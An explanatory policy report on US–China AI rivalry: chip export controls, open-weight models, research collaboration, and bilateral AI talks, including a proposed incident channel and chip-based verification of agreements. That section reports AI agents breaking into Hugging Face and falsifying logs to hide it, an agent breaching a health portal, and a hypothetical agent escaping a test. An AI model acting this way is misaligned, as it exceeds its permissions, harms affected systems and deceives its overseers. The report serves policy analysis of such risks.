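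To get more from these chips, Tencent's engineers built the model from many specialised parts, of which only a few work on each request. They stored numbers with fewer digits, which saves memory and speeds up calculations. They also split the model across many chips and used software that reduces the time chips spend waiting for one another.

Chinese companies also used restricted chips. Tencent reported in its publications that it used the A100 and H100 for two smaller projects. Gupta and colleagues tested whether published code could reveal the hardware when a company did not name it. Tencent's code used a software library that works only with Nvidia chips, a number format found only on recent ones, and a fast connection that Nvidia reserves for data centres. From this, they could narrow the list to a few chips but could not tell an H20 from an H100.

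Gupta and colleagues describe three routes to restricted chips:

- Companies bought large stocks before each new rule took effect.
- They bought smuggled chips, or used subsidiaries that were not on American blacklists.
- They rented chips from cloud companies, as the blacklisted firms iFlytek and SenseTime reportedly did.

Their evidence shows more clearly that restricted chips get past the controls than that the controls are futile. Tencent may have bought its A100s legally before October 2022, and the project that reported using H100s used only eight. Tencent trained one good model on weaker chips, but it might have done better with stronger ones. American companies can use the same efficient methods on larger numbers of better chips, so a technique that halves the compute every company needs leaves a sevenfold advantage in compute unchanged.

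Smuggling and renting do reduce the advantage. By the earlier estimates, Chinese companies may get almost half of their compute this way. The November 2026 rule could remove much of the rented part if BIS enforces it. South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers have already suspended some shipments to Chinese customers in response, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*.

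### Open-weight models as a response

A company short of chips can't serve every customer, but if it publishes its model, other people can run it on their own hardware. Users also gain some protection, because no foreign supplier can switch off a model they have already downloaded. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examines whether American controls coincided with a Chinese move towards open models.

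Jin and colleagues counted *forks* on GitHub, which are copies of a software project that developers make in their own accounts, usually to change it or build on it. They looked at the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip factories, and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They compared forks of projects related to large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with forks of other projects, using the week before each event as the baseline.

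Weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 143 per 1,000 projects in the group associated with China and by 12 per 1,000 in the group associated with the United States. The difference was largest around the export rules that directly limited access to advanced compute.

Comparing language-model projects with other projects helps rule out explanations such as a general increase in Chinese activity on GitHub, which should have raised forks of both. But the comparison can't rule out events that increased Chinese interest in language models specifically. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the December rules, and developers would probably have copied its code with or without new controls. The timing of the controls also isn't random, because Washington tends to tighten them when Chinese AI is advancing quickly. Jin and colleagues therefore describe the controls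 as "associated with" the rise and do not claim that they caused it.

The study also identifies countries crudely. It assigns every fork made between midnight and 6 p.m. to China and the rest to the United States. If these times are in universal time, as in GitHub's public records, the "Chinese" period includes the working day in India and Europe and the morning in New York. Because that period lasts 18 hours, a worldwide increase spread evenly over the day would be three times as large in the "Chinese" group as in the American one. The actual increase was twelve times as large, so the hours alone don't explain it, but some of the extra forks may have come from outside China.

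Jin and colleagues also found that, after October 2022, the number of Chinese papers on saving compute increased relative to the number of American ones. The topics included smaller models, more efficient training and AI that runs on phones. This fits the idea that shortages steer research. But they measured the difference in the number of papers, not in the share of each country's papers, so the measure would also rise if China were publishing more about AI in general.

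China had reasons to favour openness before the controls. Its government encouraged open-source communities in the Five-Year Plan that began in 2021. Open models also help a newcomer attract developers, which may be why Meta, an American company with no shortage of Nvidia chips, published Llama. The controls probably strengthened a strategy that already suited Chinese companies. Z.ai and Moonshot have since moved from a mix of open and closed models towards more open ones, and Xi called for open-source development at the opening of a major AI conference in Shanghai in 2026.

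The result is a form of influence that chip controls can't easily limit. Jin and colleagues found that researchers in the United States and China mention Chinese open models in their papers at similar rates. American patents almost never mention them, though companies may have legal and political reasons to leave them out.

### What restriction does for the leader

In the short run, restricting chips gives the leader a larger share of the world's compute. How much this helps depends on when AI matters most and how fast the rising power's chip industry grows. Suppose that without restrictions, the rising power would buy 10 units of compute a year from abroad and make 1 at home, with home production growing 20 percent a year. Restrictions cut its foreign supply to 2 units and raise home production to 2, because local buyers turn to local chipmakers. Home production then grows faster than 20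 percent a year, because chipmakers have more customers and more money for research.

| Year | New compute without restriction | With restriction, home production grows 30% a year | With restriction, home production grows 60% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 12.1 | 7.7 | 15.1 |
| 7 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 35.6 |

Under restriction, the rising power gets more new compute than it otherwise would from the fifth year onward if its home production grows 60 percent a year, and from the eighth if it grows 30 percent. A leader that expects a decisive breakthrough within three years should restrict in both cases, while one that expects AI to spread through the economy over decades should worry more about the later years. The table assumes that foreign purchases would have stayed at 10. If they would have grown by 30 percent a year, the rising power would not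 come out ahead until the ninth year, even with 60 percent growth at home. Restriction is therefore more effective during a boom like the current one, when Chinese companies would be buying more chips every year.

American companies bear part of the cost of export controls. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by Matteo Crosignani and co-authors, examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under the controls. The suppliers cut ties with those customers and with other Chinese companies that the controls did not cover. The suppliers did not replace these customers with others at home or in friendly countries. Their combined market value fell by about $130 billion, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing declined.

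Lower sales can also leave chip companies with less money for research, which could weaken the lead that the controls are supposed to protect. This risk is smaller for Nvidia while demand exceeds supply, because other customers will buy the chips that it can't sell to China. The risk is larger for chips designed only for China, such as the H20. Nvidia had to write off billions of dollars of unsold H20s when Washington required licences to export them.

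A leader also has to consider how its policies change what its rival invents. Yan Bai, Keyu Jin and Dan Lu model this in *Technological Rivalry and Optimal Dynamic Policy in an Open Economy* (2023). In their model, countries trade and improve their technology through research. A government can gain by influencing which industries its rival innovates in, even if companies at home already do the right amount of research. This is because foreign research makes imports cheaper but also creates competition for exports.

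By this reasoning, restricting chip sales could leave the United States worse off economically. The United States sells advanced chips, so it benefits if Chinese companies research other things, and refusing to sell them chips makes Chinese chip research more profitable. The model concerns economic welfare, however, and a government might accept that loss to keep a rival's armed forces weaker.

Allies may also start to doubt that the leader is a reliable supplier. In June 2026 the United States required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it withdrew the models everywhere until July. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that this showed allied governments they could lose access within days. It advises smaller countries to negotiate guarantees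 and keep open-weight models as a backup. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a control meant to protect an American advantage could send customers to China.

The chip controls seem to have slowed China's access to compute without stopping it from producing models a few months behind the best. They are more useful for gaining a few years than as a permanent barrier. The controls on chipmaking equipment are likely to stay effective longest, because they limit how quickly China can replace the chips it can't buy.

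### What self-reliance does for the rising power

For China, the short-run effects are mostly bad. Its companies pay more for compute, use more electricity for the same work and spend engineers' time adapting software to weaker chips. If Sacks was right that Beijing turned away the H200, it gave up compute its AI companies could have used immediately. That choice makes sense if Beijing thinks American permission won't last. The rules changed direction twice in 2026, and a developer who builds everything on Nvidia chips would be exposed to the next change.

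Self-reliance becomes more attractive to China over time. Every Chinese data centre that uses Huawei chips gives Huawei money and experience, and gives programmers a reason to write software for its chips. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research finding that American restrictions appeared to encourage Chinese companies to replace foreign technology with their own. A secure domestic supply of chips would also make future American threats less effective, including threats unrelated to AI.

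But protecting chipmakers can hurt the companies that use chips, as the United States found when its 1980s agreement with Japan raised memory prices. If adoption across the economy matters most, as Ding argues, expensive domestic chips could slow the spread of AI in the factories and hospitals where China most wants it. Open-weight models reduce this problem because users can choose small ones that run on cheaper hardware. Beijing could reduce it further by buying foreign chips where they are available while still funding its own industry, though local chipmakers would then have fewer guaranteed customers.

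China can consider replacing foreign chips because it has a huge market, many engineers, and chipmakers that already produce usable AI chips. A smaller or poorer rising power that tried this would pay the same early costs with much less chance of catching up. India, which still depends on foreign chips for its national computing programme, has more to gain from using several suppliers than from trying to make everything itself.

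## What do both sides gain from joint research?

Scientists from two countries who work together share ideas, even when export controls keep chips from crossing the border. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Since 2018 the United States has discouraged some of this work for fear of helping a rival. Whether that policy makes sense depends on how much each country gains from the collaboration, and on whether China gains more.

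### What joint papers achieve

AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2023), in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, used about 5.4 million AI papers published since 2000. They assigned each paper to the country where its last author worked, because the last author usually runs the laboratory. They counted an American-led paper as joint if at least one co-author worked in China, and a Chinese-led paper as joint if at least one worked in the United States. They measured a paper's impact by the number of citations it received within two years.

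Joint papers tend to have more authors, and many come from famous universities, so they would probably get more citations anyway. To allow for this, AlShebli and colleagues compared them only with papers from the same year, with the same team size and a last author at the same institution.

| Papers from 2015 to 2018 | Average citations, joint papers | Average citations, matched papers without the other country | Difference |
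|---|---|---|---|
| American-led | 13.69 | 8.61 | +59% |
| Chinese-led | 9.52 | 6.16 | +55% |

The gains were less equal in earlier years. From 2005 to 2014, Chinese-led papers with American co-authors received 77 to 121 percent more citations than matched papers, while American-led papers showed no statistically reliable gain from Chinese co-authors until 2015.

AlShebli and colleagues added several checks in the version they published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024. The citation gain was larger in AI than in seven other areas of computer science. Joint papers also got into five leading AI conferences at higher rates, and reviewers there do not see the authors' names.

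### Strong teams may choose each other

These comparisons do not show that collaboration caused the extra citations. A professor might save the most promising project for a team that includes the best foreign researchers, and the paper would have done well wherever its authors lived. AlShebli and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing papers with the same last author, and joint papers were still cited more. But the ability of the other authors and the quality of the ideas could also differ.

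The 2023 version also tested whether American and Chinese teams finish only their best joint projects because working across a twelve-hour time difference is tiresome. If so, joint papers by Canadian and South Korean scientists, who face a similar time difference, should also get extra citations. AlShebli and colleagues found no such gain, but they could match only 169 Canadian-led and 103 Korean-led joint papers, too few to rule out a gain of around 30 percent. The time difference could therefore explain part of the American and Chinese result, but probably not all of it.

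Joint papers may also get more citations because scientists in both countries already know some of the authors. AlShebli and colleagues tried to remove this effect by counting only citations from abroad. But for an American-led paper, citations from China count as foreign, so their count still includes citations from the readers a Chinese co-author is most likely to bring.

The averages may also depend on a few very highly cited papers. The margin of error for American-led joint papers runs from 11.4 to 16.0 citations, much wider than the 9.1 to 9.9 for Chinese-led ones. Joint AI papers are probably somewhat better than they would have been without the partnership, but 59 percent is best read as an upper limit.

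### More joint papers, but fewer than expected

The number of joint AI papers grew for decades, but so did the total number of AI papers. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) therefore compared the real pattern of collaboration with a random one to find out whether the United States and China were drawing closer. It used 1,992,760 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 to build a network for each year, linking countries whose scientists had written papers together.

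For each year they then generated 500 random networks that kept, on average, each country's number of partners and total number of joint papers, but left to chance who worked with whom. The average over the 500 networks gave the expected number of joint papers for each pair of countries. A pair's *z-score* is its real number of joint papers minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation across the random networks. If the random networks give two countries 1,000 joint papers on average, with a standard deviation of 100, and the countries really wrote 800, their z-score is −2.

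A simplified version of the method shows how two countries' joint papers can increase but still fall relative to the expected number. Suppose the expected number is proportional to the two countries' totals of international papers multiplied together, divided by the world total. If both countries triple their totals while the world total doubles, the expected number rises 4.5-fold. If their joint papers only triple, the ratio of actual to expected papers falls by a third.

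Since 2008, the United States and China have written more AI papers together than any other pair of countries, but the number has grown more slowly than expected since the 2000s. They also cite each other less than expected. From 2017 to 2021, the United States had significantly strong ties (an average z-score above 2) with 46 countries. China had such ties with 17, mostly neighbours or long-standing partners such as Pakistan and Vietnam. Over the longer period, Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and further from China, while France, Japan and Canada moved closer to both.

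Gallo and colleagues conclude that the two countries are holding back from joint research. If so, rivalry can't be the whole reason, because the gap opened long before Washington began to restrict research ties. Britain, Germany, France and Italy are on good terms, yet they are not significantly linked to one another either. Countries that do a lot of research may have less need to work with each other. The model also leaves out distance and language, which make some partnerships easier than others.

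### The decline since 2019

More recent counts show a sharper break. In *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think-tank in Canberra, examined more than seven million papers on 74 critical technologies and found that joint American and Chinese work peaked in 2019. American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and now take part in just over a quarter, though the United States is still China's largest partner. Across all fields, Clarivate, a company that tracks scientific publishing, found that China's joint work with Britain, Germany and Australia had returned to its earlier level by 2024, but its work with the United States had not.

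Joint American and Chinese research held up longer in AI than in other fields. Japanese government analysts found that joint papers fell by 5 percent in 2021, but Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found that AI was an exception. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI papers and found that collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021. They call the period since 2022 one of "strategic bifurcation".

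Some of the decline reflects the growth of research within China. According to *The Securitization of Science* (2026), papers with no foreign author rose from 77 to 82 percent of China's output between 2018 and 2025, though total output grew so much that the number with foreign co-authors still increased. The pandemic also kept scientists from travelling. But *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) cites a fall in the number of authors with posts in both countries as direct evidence that politics played a part. Scientific American reports that their number fell by more than 20 percent between 2019 and 2021.

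### The China Initiative

People who have moved between the United States and China write many of the two countries' joint papers. AlShebli and colleagues found that after AI scientists moved from the United States to China, about 54 percent of their papers had an American co-author, compared with 3 percent for similar scientists in China who had not moved. For scientists who moved from China to the United States, the figures for Chinese co-authors were 42 and 1.5 percent. Nearly all of these scientists were of Asian descent, and many came under suspicion in 2018.

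That November the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and trade-secret theft. According to ASPI, it at first mainly prosecuted academics for not declaring ties to Chinese institutions in federal grant applications. The department ended it in February 2022. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) describes its effect on scientists of Chinese origin in the United States. Most felt the threat of investigation, and many felt unwelcome and afraid to do research, though an overwhelming majority still wanted to contribute to American science.

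Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, estimated the harm to careers. They compared 6,926 scientists in the United States who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 with a matched group of 13,685 who had worked only with other foreign colleagues. The two groups were alike before 2019. Afterwards, those who had worked with Chinese colleagues received 17.5 percent less federal research money a year than the matched group. By the end of 2021, 8 percent of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5 percent of the matched group.

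Many scientists changed their subject, including Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Those who switched generally lost less funding, but switching did not protect scientists who were of Asian descent, early in their careers or in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology. Li and colleagues attribute the whole difference to political tension, although the pandemic may have hurt people with partners in China more than others. They also can't tell how much of the loss came from rejected applications and how much from scientists who stopped applying.

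China's loss appears in the quality of its papers. In 2018, Chinese papers with no foreign author received 15 percent fewer citations than the world average for their field and year, while those with foreign co-authors received at least 70 percent more, according to *The Securitization of Science*. By 2025 the purely domestic papers had reached the average but still trailed those with foreign co-authors. As with the AI papers, some of the gap exists because stronger scientists find foreign partners more easily.

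China has also discouraged joint research. In 2020 its science ministry began encouraging scholars to publish in domestic journals, which makes foreign partners less useful to them.

### The security case and the 2024 agreement

Supporters of limits on joint research worry first about technology transfer. China's policy of civil-military fusion encourages universities and companies to share their work with the armed forces, so civilian research can end up serving military projects. In 2018 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) reported that Australian universities were working with the Chinese military, often through universities that looked civilian and sometimes with Australian public money. Members of Congress who want to revive the China Initiative speak of China's "malign ambitions to steal American research".

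A ban on joint papers protects little knowledge, though, because anyone can read a published paper. Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, credit China's fast progress partly to open papers and algorithms and to scientists who came home from abroad. They found that China's delay in taking up American research topics had disappeared by 2018. Working side by side passes on practical know-how that papers leave out, as in the nuclear safety exchanges described earlier. The security case for restricting joint research is therefore stronger for fields such as chipmaking, where that know-how matters most, than for AI methods that researchers publish with their code.

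Unequal access to data is another American complaint. Scientists anywhere can use many American databases, while China restricts what its researchers may send abroad. Fairer terms may be a better answer than less cooperation, and Washington sought them when it renewed the two governments' science agreement.

Deng Xiaoping and Jimmy Carter signed that agreement in 1979. Its last five-year term ended in 2023, and in December 2024 the two governments extended it for five years from 27 August 2024 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years*, 2024). It now covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI (McKenzie, *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*, 2024). It also adds protections for researchers' safety and strengthens the terms on transparency and data reciprocity (ABC News, *US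 updates a science and technology pact with China*). An American official gave earthquake sensor data as an example of what the two sides would share (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Some Republicans objected that Trump, who was about to take office, should have made the decision.

The agreement covers cooperation between government bodies, so university scientists can still write AI papers together without it. China wants more than this. *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026), published in July by the state newspaper China Daily, reports a call for Washington to lift its limits.

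### Who gains more?

Between 2015 and 2018, having Chinese co-authors was associated with about five extra citations per American-led AI paper, and having American co-authors with about three per Chinese-led paper, but the gains were nearly equal in percentage terms.

Both gains are small compared with each country's total. In 2018, joint work made up about 6 percent of the AI papers led from each country. If collaboration caused the whole difference in citations between joint and ordinary papers, and the same scientists would otherwise have written the same number of ordinary papers, a rough calculation suggests that ending joint work would have reduced citations to each country's AI papers by about 3 percent.

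If the joint papers would not have been written without collaboration, the loss is larger and falls more heavily on the United States. Schwaag Serger and Martins (2023) report in *An Age of Disentangled Research* that, since about 2017, joint papers have made up a larger share of American output than of Chinese output. *Research Impact, Research Output, and the Role of International Collaboration*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined the ten countries that published most from 2010 to 2019. Removing all papers written with China reduced its partners' output proportionally more than China's own. AlShebli and colleagues add that American AI papers do best when written with China, while Chinese papers do better with several other countries, including Britain and Canada, than with the United States. They suggest the United States may therefore have more to lose, though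 they call this result exploratory.

China also leads a growing share of its joint research with the United States. Wu, Esposito and Evans (2024), in *China's Rising Leadership in Global Science*, trained a model to identify each team's leaders from published statements of what each author did. Scientists in China made up about 30 percent of the leaders in joint American and Chinese teams in 2010 and 45 percent in 2023. If this trend continues, the two countries will have equal numbers of leaders by 2027 or 2028. Relative to the number of Chinese scientists taking part, however, leadership is not forecast to be equal until after 2087, so most of China's participants still play supporting roles. This could benefit China, since junior team members have the most to learn.

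### Work that companies don't publish

All of these studies count published papers, and AlShebli and colleagues' data end in 2021, before ChatGPT. Since then the leading American companies have kept many of their best methods private, so counts of joint papers and citations miss those methods. The gains in the table come from university science and the more open company research of the 2010s, and may not apply to training today's strongest models.

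Company laboratories used to be an important link. Microsoft opened a research institute in China in 1998 under Kai-Fu Lee, who later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Microsoft gained access to Chinese talent, and China gained experienced researchers who went on to start companies there.

Direct collaboration at the top of the field is now uncommon but has not collapsed. Will Knight of Wired examined papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*. He found that 141 of the 5,290 papers in 2025 involved laboratories in both the United States and China, compared with 134 of 4,497 the year before, or about 3 percent each time. Another 106 Chinese papers used Meta's Llama. Much of the exchange now happens through open-weight models like this one, which a rival can study without meeting the people who built them.

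A joint project on training methods would probably help a Chinese company more than an American one, because the American company has more unpublished knowledge to give away and can already study the models that Chinese companies release. AI safety research is better suited to cooperation, since an accident could hurt both countries. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, when it passed Britain, although Americans still do most of this work without foreign co-authors.

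## What have Washington and Beijing agreed while competing?

The science agreement that the United States and China renewed in December 2024 excludes AI, so the two governments have handled AI in separate talks. Since 2024 they have endorsed a few narrow points about the dangers of AI. None of these points is in a treaty, and most of the record consists of each government's own summaries. A point that appears in both governments' summaries is fairly safe to treat as agreed. If only one government mentions it, the other may remember the conversation differently or not want to commit itself.

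| Meeting | In both governments' accounts | In one side's account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | First official talks on AI risks | Each side's complaints about the other |
| Lima, November 2024 | People must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A "constructive relationship of strategic stability" | China: the leaders agreed to hold official talks on AI |
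| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | United States: both sides would call the technology "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | General support for keeping AI under control | United States: people must take part in major military decisions that use AI |

### From Geneva to Washington

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed to start official talks on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, according to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai. Their officials met in Geneva the following May and discussed the risks of AI and how to govern it. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions.

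In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Without that control, an automated system might mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch before anyone could check. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written in mid-2026, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached by then.

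The Geneva talks did not continue after Trump returned to office. Asia Society mainly blames both governments for sending general diplomats and White House officials instead of staff from institutions that understood and had authority over advanced models. That probably made the talks easier to drop, but new administrations often abandon their predecessors' projects anyway.

A few days after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington issued no matching statement at the time, Asia Society notes. In July, American newspapers reported plans for a September meeting, which would be the first official AI dialogue of Trump's presidency, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set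 to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

People in the two countries explained the talks differently, though both explanations could be true. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared that Beijing was pulling ahead, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributes the talks to growing concern about catastrophic risks to humanity.

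When Xi visited Washington in late September, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), so the term does not refer only to the far more capable systems that researchers call superintelligence. Xinhua still wrote "artificial intelligence" in November.

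Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had pushed for the channel in the preparatory talks, but it was more a plan than a working system. The White House gave no start date and did not say which incidents the channel would cover or what information the two sides would share, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom.

### Shenzhen and the weeks after it

Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that he expected the next meeting to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said there should be "no illusions" about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

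Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI that "always remains under human control". The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). But Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he rejected global regulation of AI during the same trip.

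Bessent made the most specific claim a day later. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would go much further than the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons.

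Xinhua's report of the meeting does not mention military AI. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with what Bessent said but does not confirm it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human involvement is enough. Project Maven's users could identify 80 targets an hour, so an officer who had to approve each one would have 45 seconds per target. That might satisfy the agreement's wording without leaving the officer time to think.

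Military contacts have also grown. Officials who handle crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a group that works to prevent dangerous encounters at sea met in Shanghai later that month. But a memorandum on preventing accidents remains unfinished, partly because American officials disagree about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the official in that headline, said on 1 December that the United States wanted strategic stability but would insist on a favourable balance of power in Asia.

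Relations had already worsened over business. On 30 November three American agencies warned companies that China had become a riskier place to operate, and Beijing accused Washington of "smearing" it, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where the main unresolved issues are tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.

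### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in California and breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. Officials in Beijing would see an attack from American servers and could not easily tell whether Washington had ordered it. A quick message with evidence that it was an accident might stop them from retaliating.

Such accidents have already happened. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American site for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA asked several specialists what a channel for incidents like these would need.

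Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, starts with reporting inside each country, because a government can't warn its rival about an accident it hasn't heard of. Companies would have to report serious incidents to their own government first. In the United States, much of the oversight of AI companies is still voluntary. In autumn 2026 the heads of six large companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, which Trump called "morally binding". Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* quotes critics who object that the accord lets the companies define safety themselves and sets no penalties.

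China has more formal control over its companies. Its internet regulator, which works with the country's computer emergency centre, requires developers of large language models to pass a security assessment. But Asia Society finds that China, too, lacks a body with the skill and authority to judge the dangers of the most advanced models.

The governments would then need to decide which incidents are serious enough to report to each other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's.

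A low threshold could produce too many warnings, since companies and security researchers are investigating thousands of problematic incidents, according to a report that Nautilus cites. A high threshold might leave the channel unused for years, so its first users would have to learn how it works during a crisis. Routine test messages would reduce that problem. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly argues that the two governments should form a "habit of talking" before they need it.

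Triolo also expects each side to need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The obvious place for them in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models from the leading American companies but can't order a company to do anything. The White House forced out its new head in April 2026 after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations for a time. China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutes. It does not test models itself, though some of its members do.

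Melanie Sisson of Brookings says that if an incident affected the systems that control nuclear weapons, word should go beyond the technical staff and reach both leaders quickly. She also separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident, so the receiving side would want proof, such as records of what the AI agent did and why. Those records might reveal how the model works or where its weaknesses are, and Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

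Governments would probably be most willing to report accidents that the other side would notice anyway. They have less reason to report an accident that stayed inside a laboratory, because reporting it would expose a weakness and gain them little. The channel is therefore better suited to preventing misunderstandings than to teaching both countries how AI systems get out of control.

### Can either side check the other's promises?

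David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, says that commitments between the two countries can't be verified, and he thinks the fears behind them are exaggerated. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

His objection matters more for some promises than for others. Nobody outside a country can confirm that a person controls its nuclear launches, because a missile looks the same whether a human or a program gives the order. But no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war, so each government has its own reasons to keep that promise. The promise about military AI that Bessent described is as hard to check and more tempting to break, since a drone that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Each government can partly check whether the other is using the incident channel. If China found an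 American AI agent in its networks and had received no warning, it would know that the channel had failed.

Verification matters most for an agreement to slow AI development, because a country that cheated might gain a large advantage. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), a guide for general readers on the forum LessWrong, covers methods a country can use alone and methods that need its rival's help. A government acting alone can study satellite images of data centres, as Epoch AI did at Horinger, and track chip sales. With its rival's cooperation, it could also send inspectors or read records kept by the chips.

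Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country declares 100,000 AI chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them, or 1 percent, for a forbidden project. If each chip keeps a tamper-proof record of its work and inspectors check *n* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one misused chip is about 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Checking 100 chips gives a 63 percent chance, and checking 450 gives a 99 percent chance.

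This calculation covers only the chips the country has declared. It might miss smuggled chips, and even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of smuggled chips in China is about 140 times the number DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Better training methods also reduce the size of the project inspectors would have to find. Finally, American engineers would have to trust a Huawei chip's records, and Chinese engineers would have to trust that Nvidia's recording device was not spying on them.

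In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress want the United States to speed up work on these tools so that countries that don't trust each other could still make agreements. They are not sure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm, but they support the work because the option to slow down will not exist later unless somebody prepares it now.

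In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Enforcement is the difficult part because no court could punish the United States or China for cheating. The main penalty would be a return to racing, and that threat works only if each side can detect cheating early. Sacks is right that neither side can be sure of doing so today, but better tools could change that. The modest agreements made so far do not depend on early detection.

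### Should they go further?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the limit of what the two countries can agree on. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. McGuire still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

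Other American specialists also set modest goals. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic aim is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home. Asia Society proposes starting with dangers that both governments already recognise, above all AI that helps people make biological or nuclear weapons. Neither government wants that knowledge to reach terrorists or other countries. The US Department of Energy has tested Anthropic's models for this danger since 2024, and China's official AI safety framework also covers it. Cybersecurity is harder to discuss, because Washington accuses China of breaking into American infrastructure and copying American models.

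Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* is more ambitious. Bishop, who writes a newsletter on China and drafted the proposal with the help of an AI model, suggests quarterly meetings in a neutral country, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Between meetings, working groups would continue on subjects such as nuclear command, engineered pathogens and financial stability. Bishop doubts that politics will allow it.

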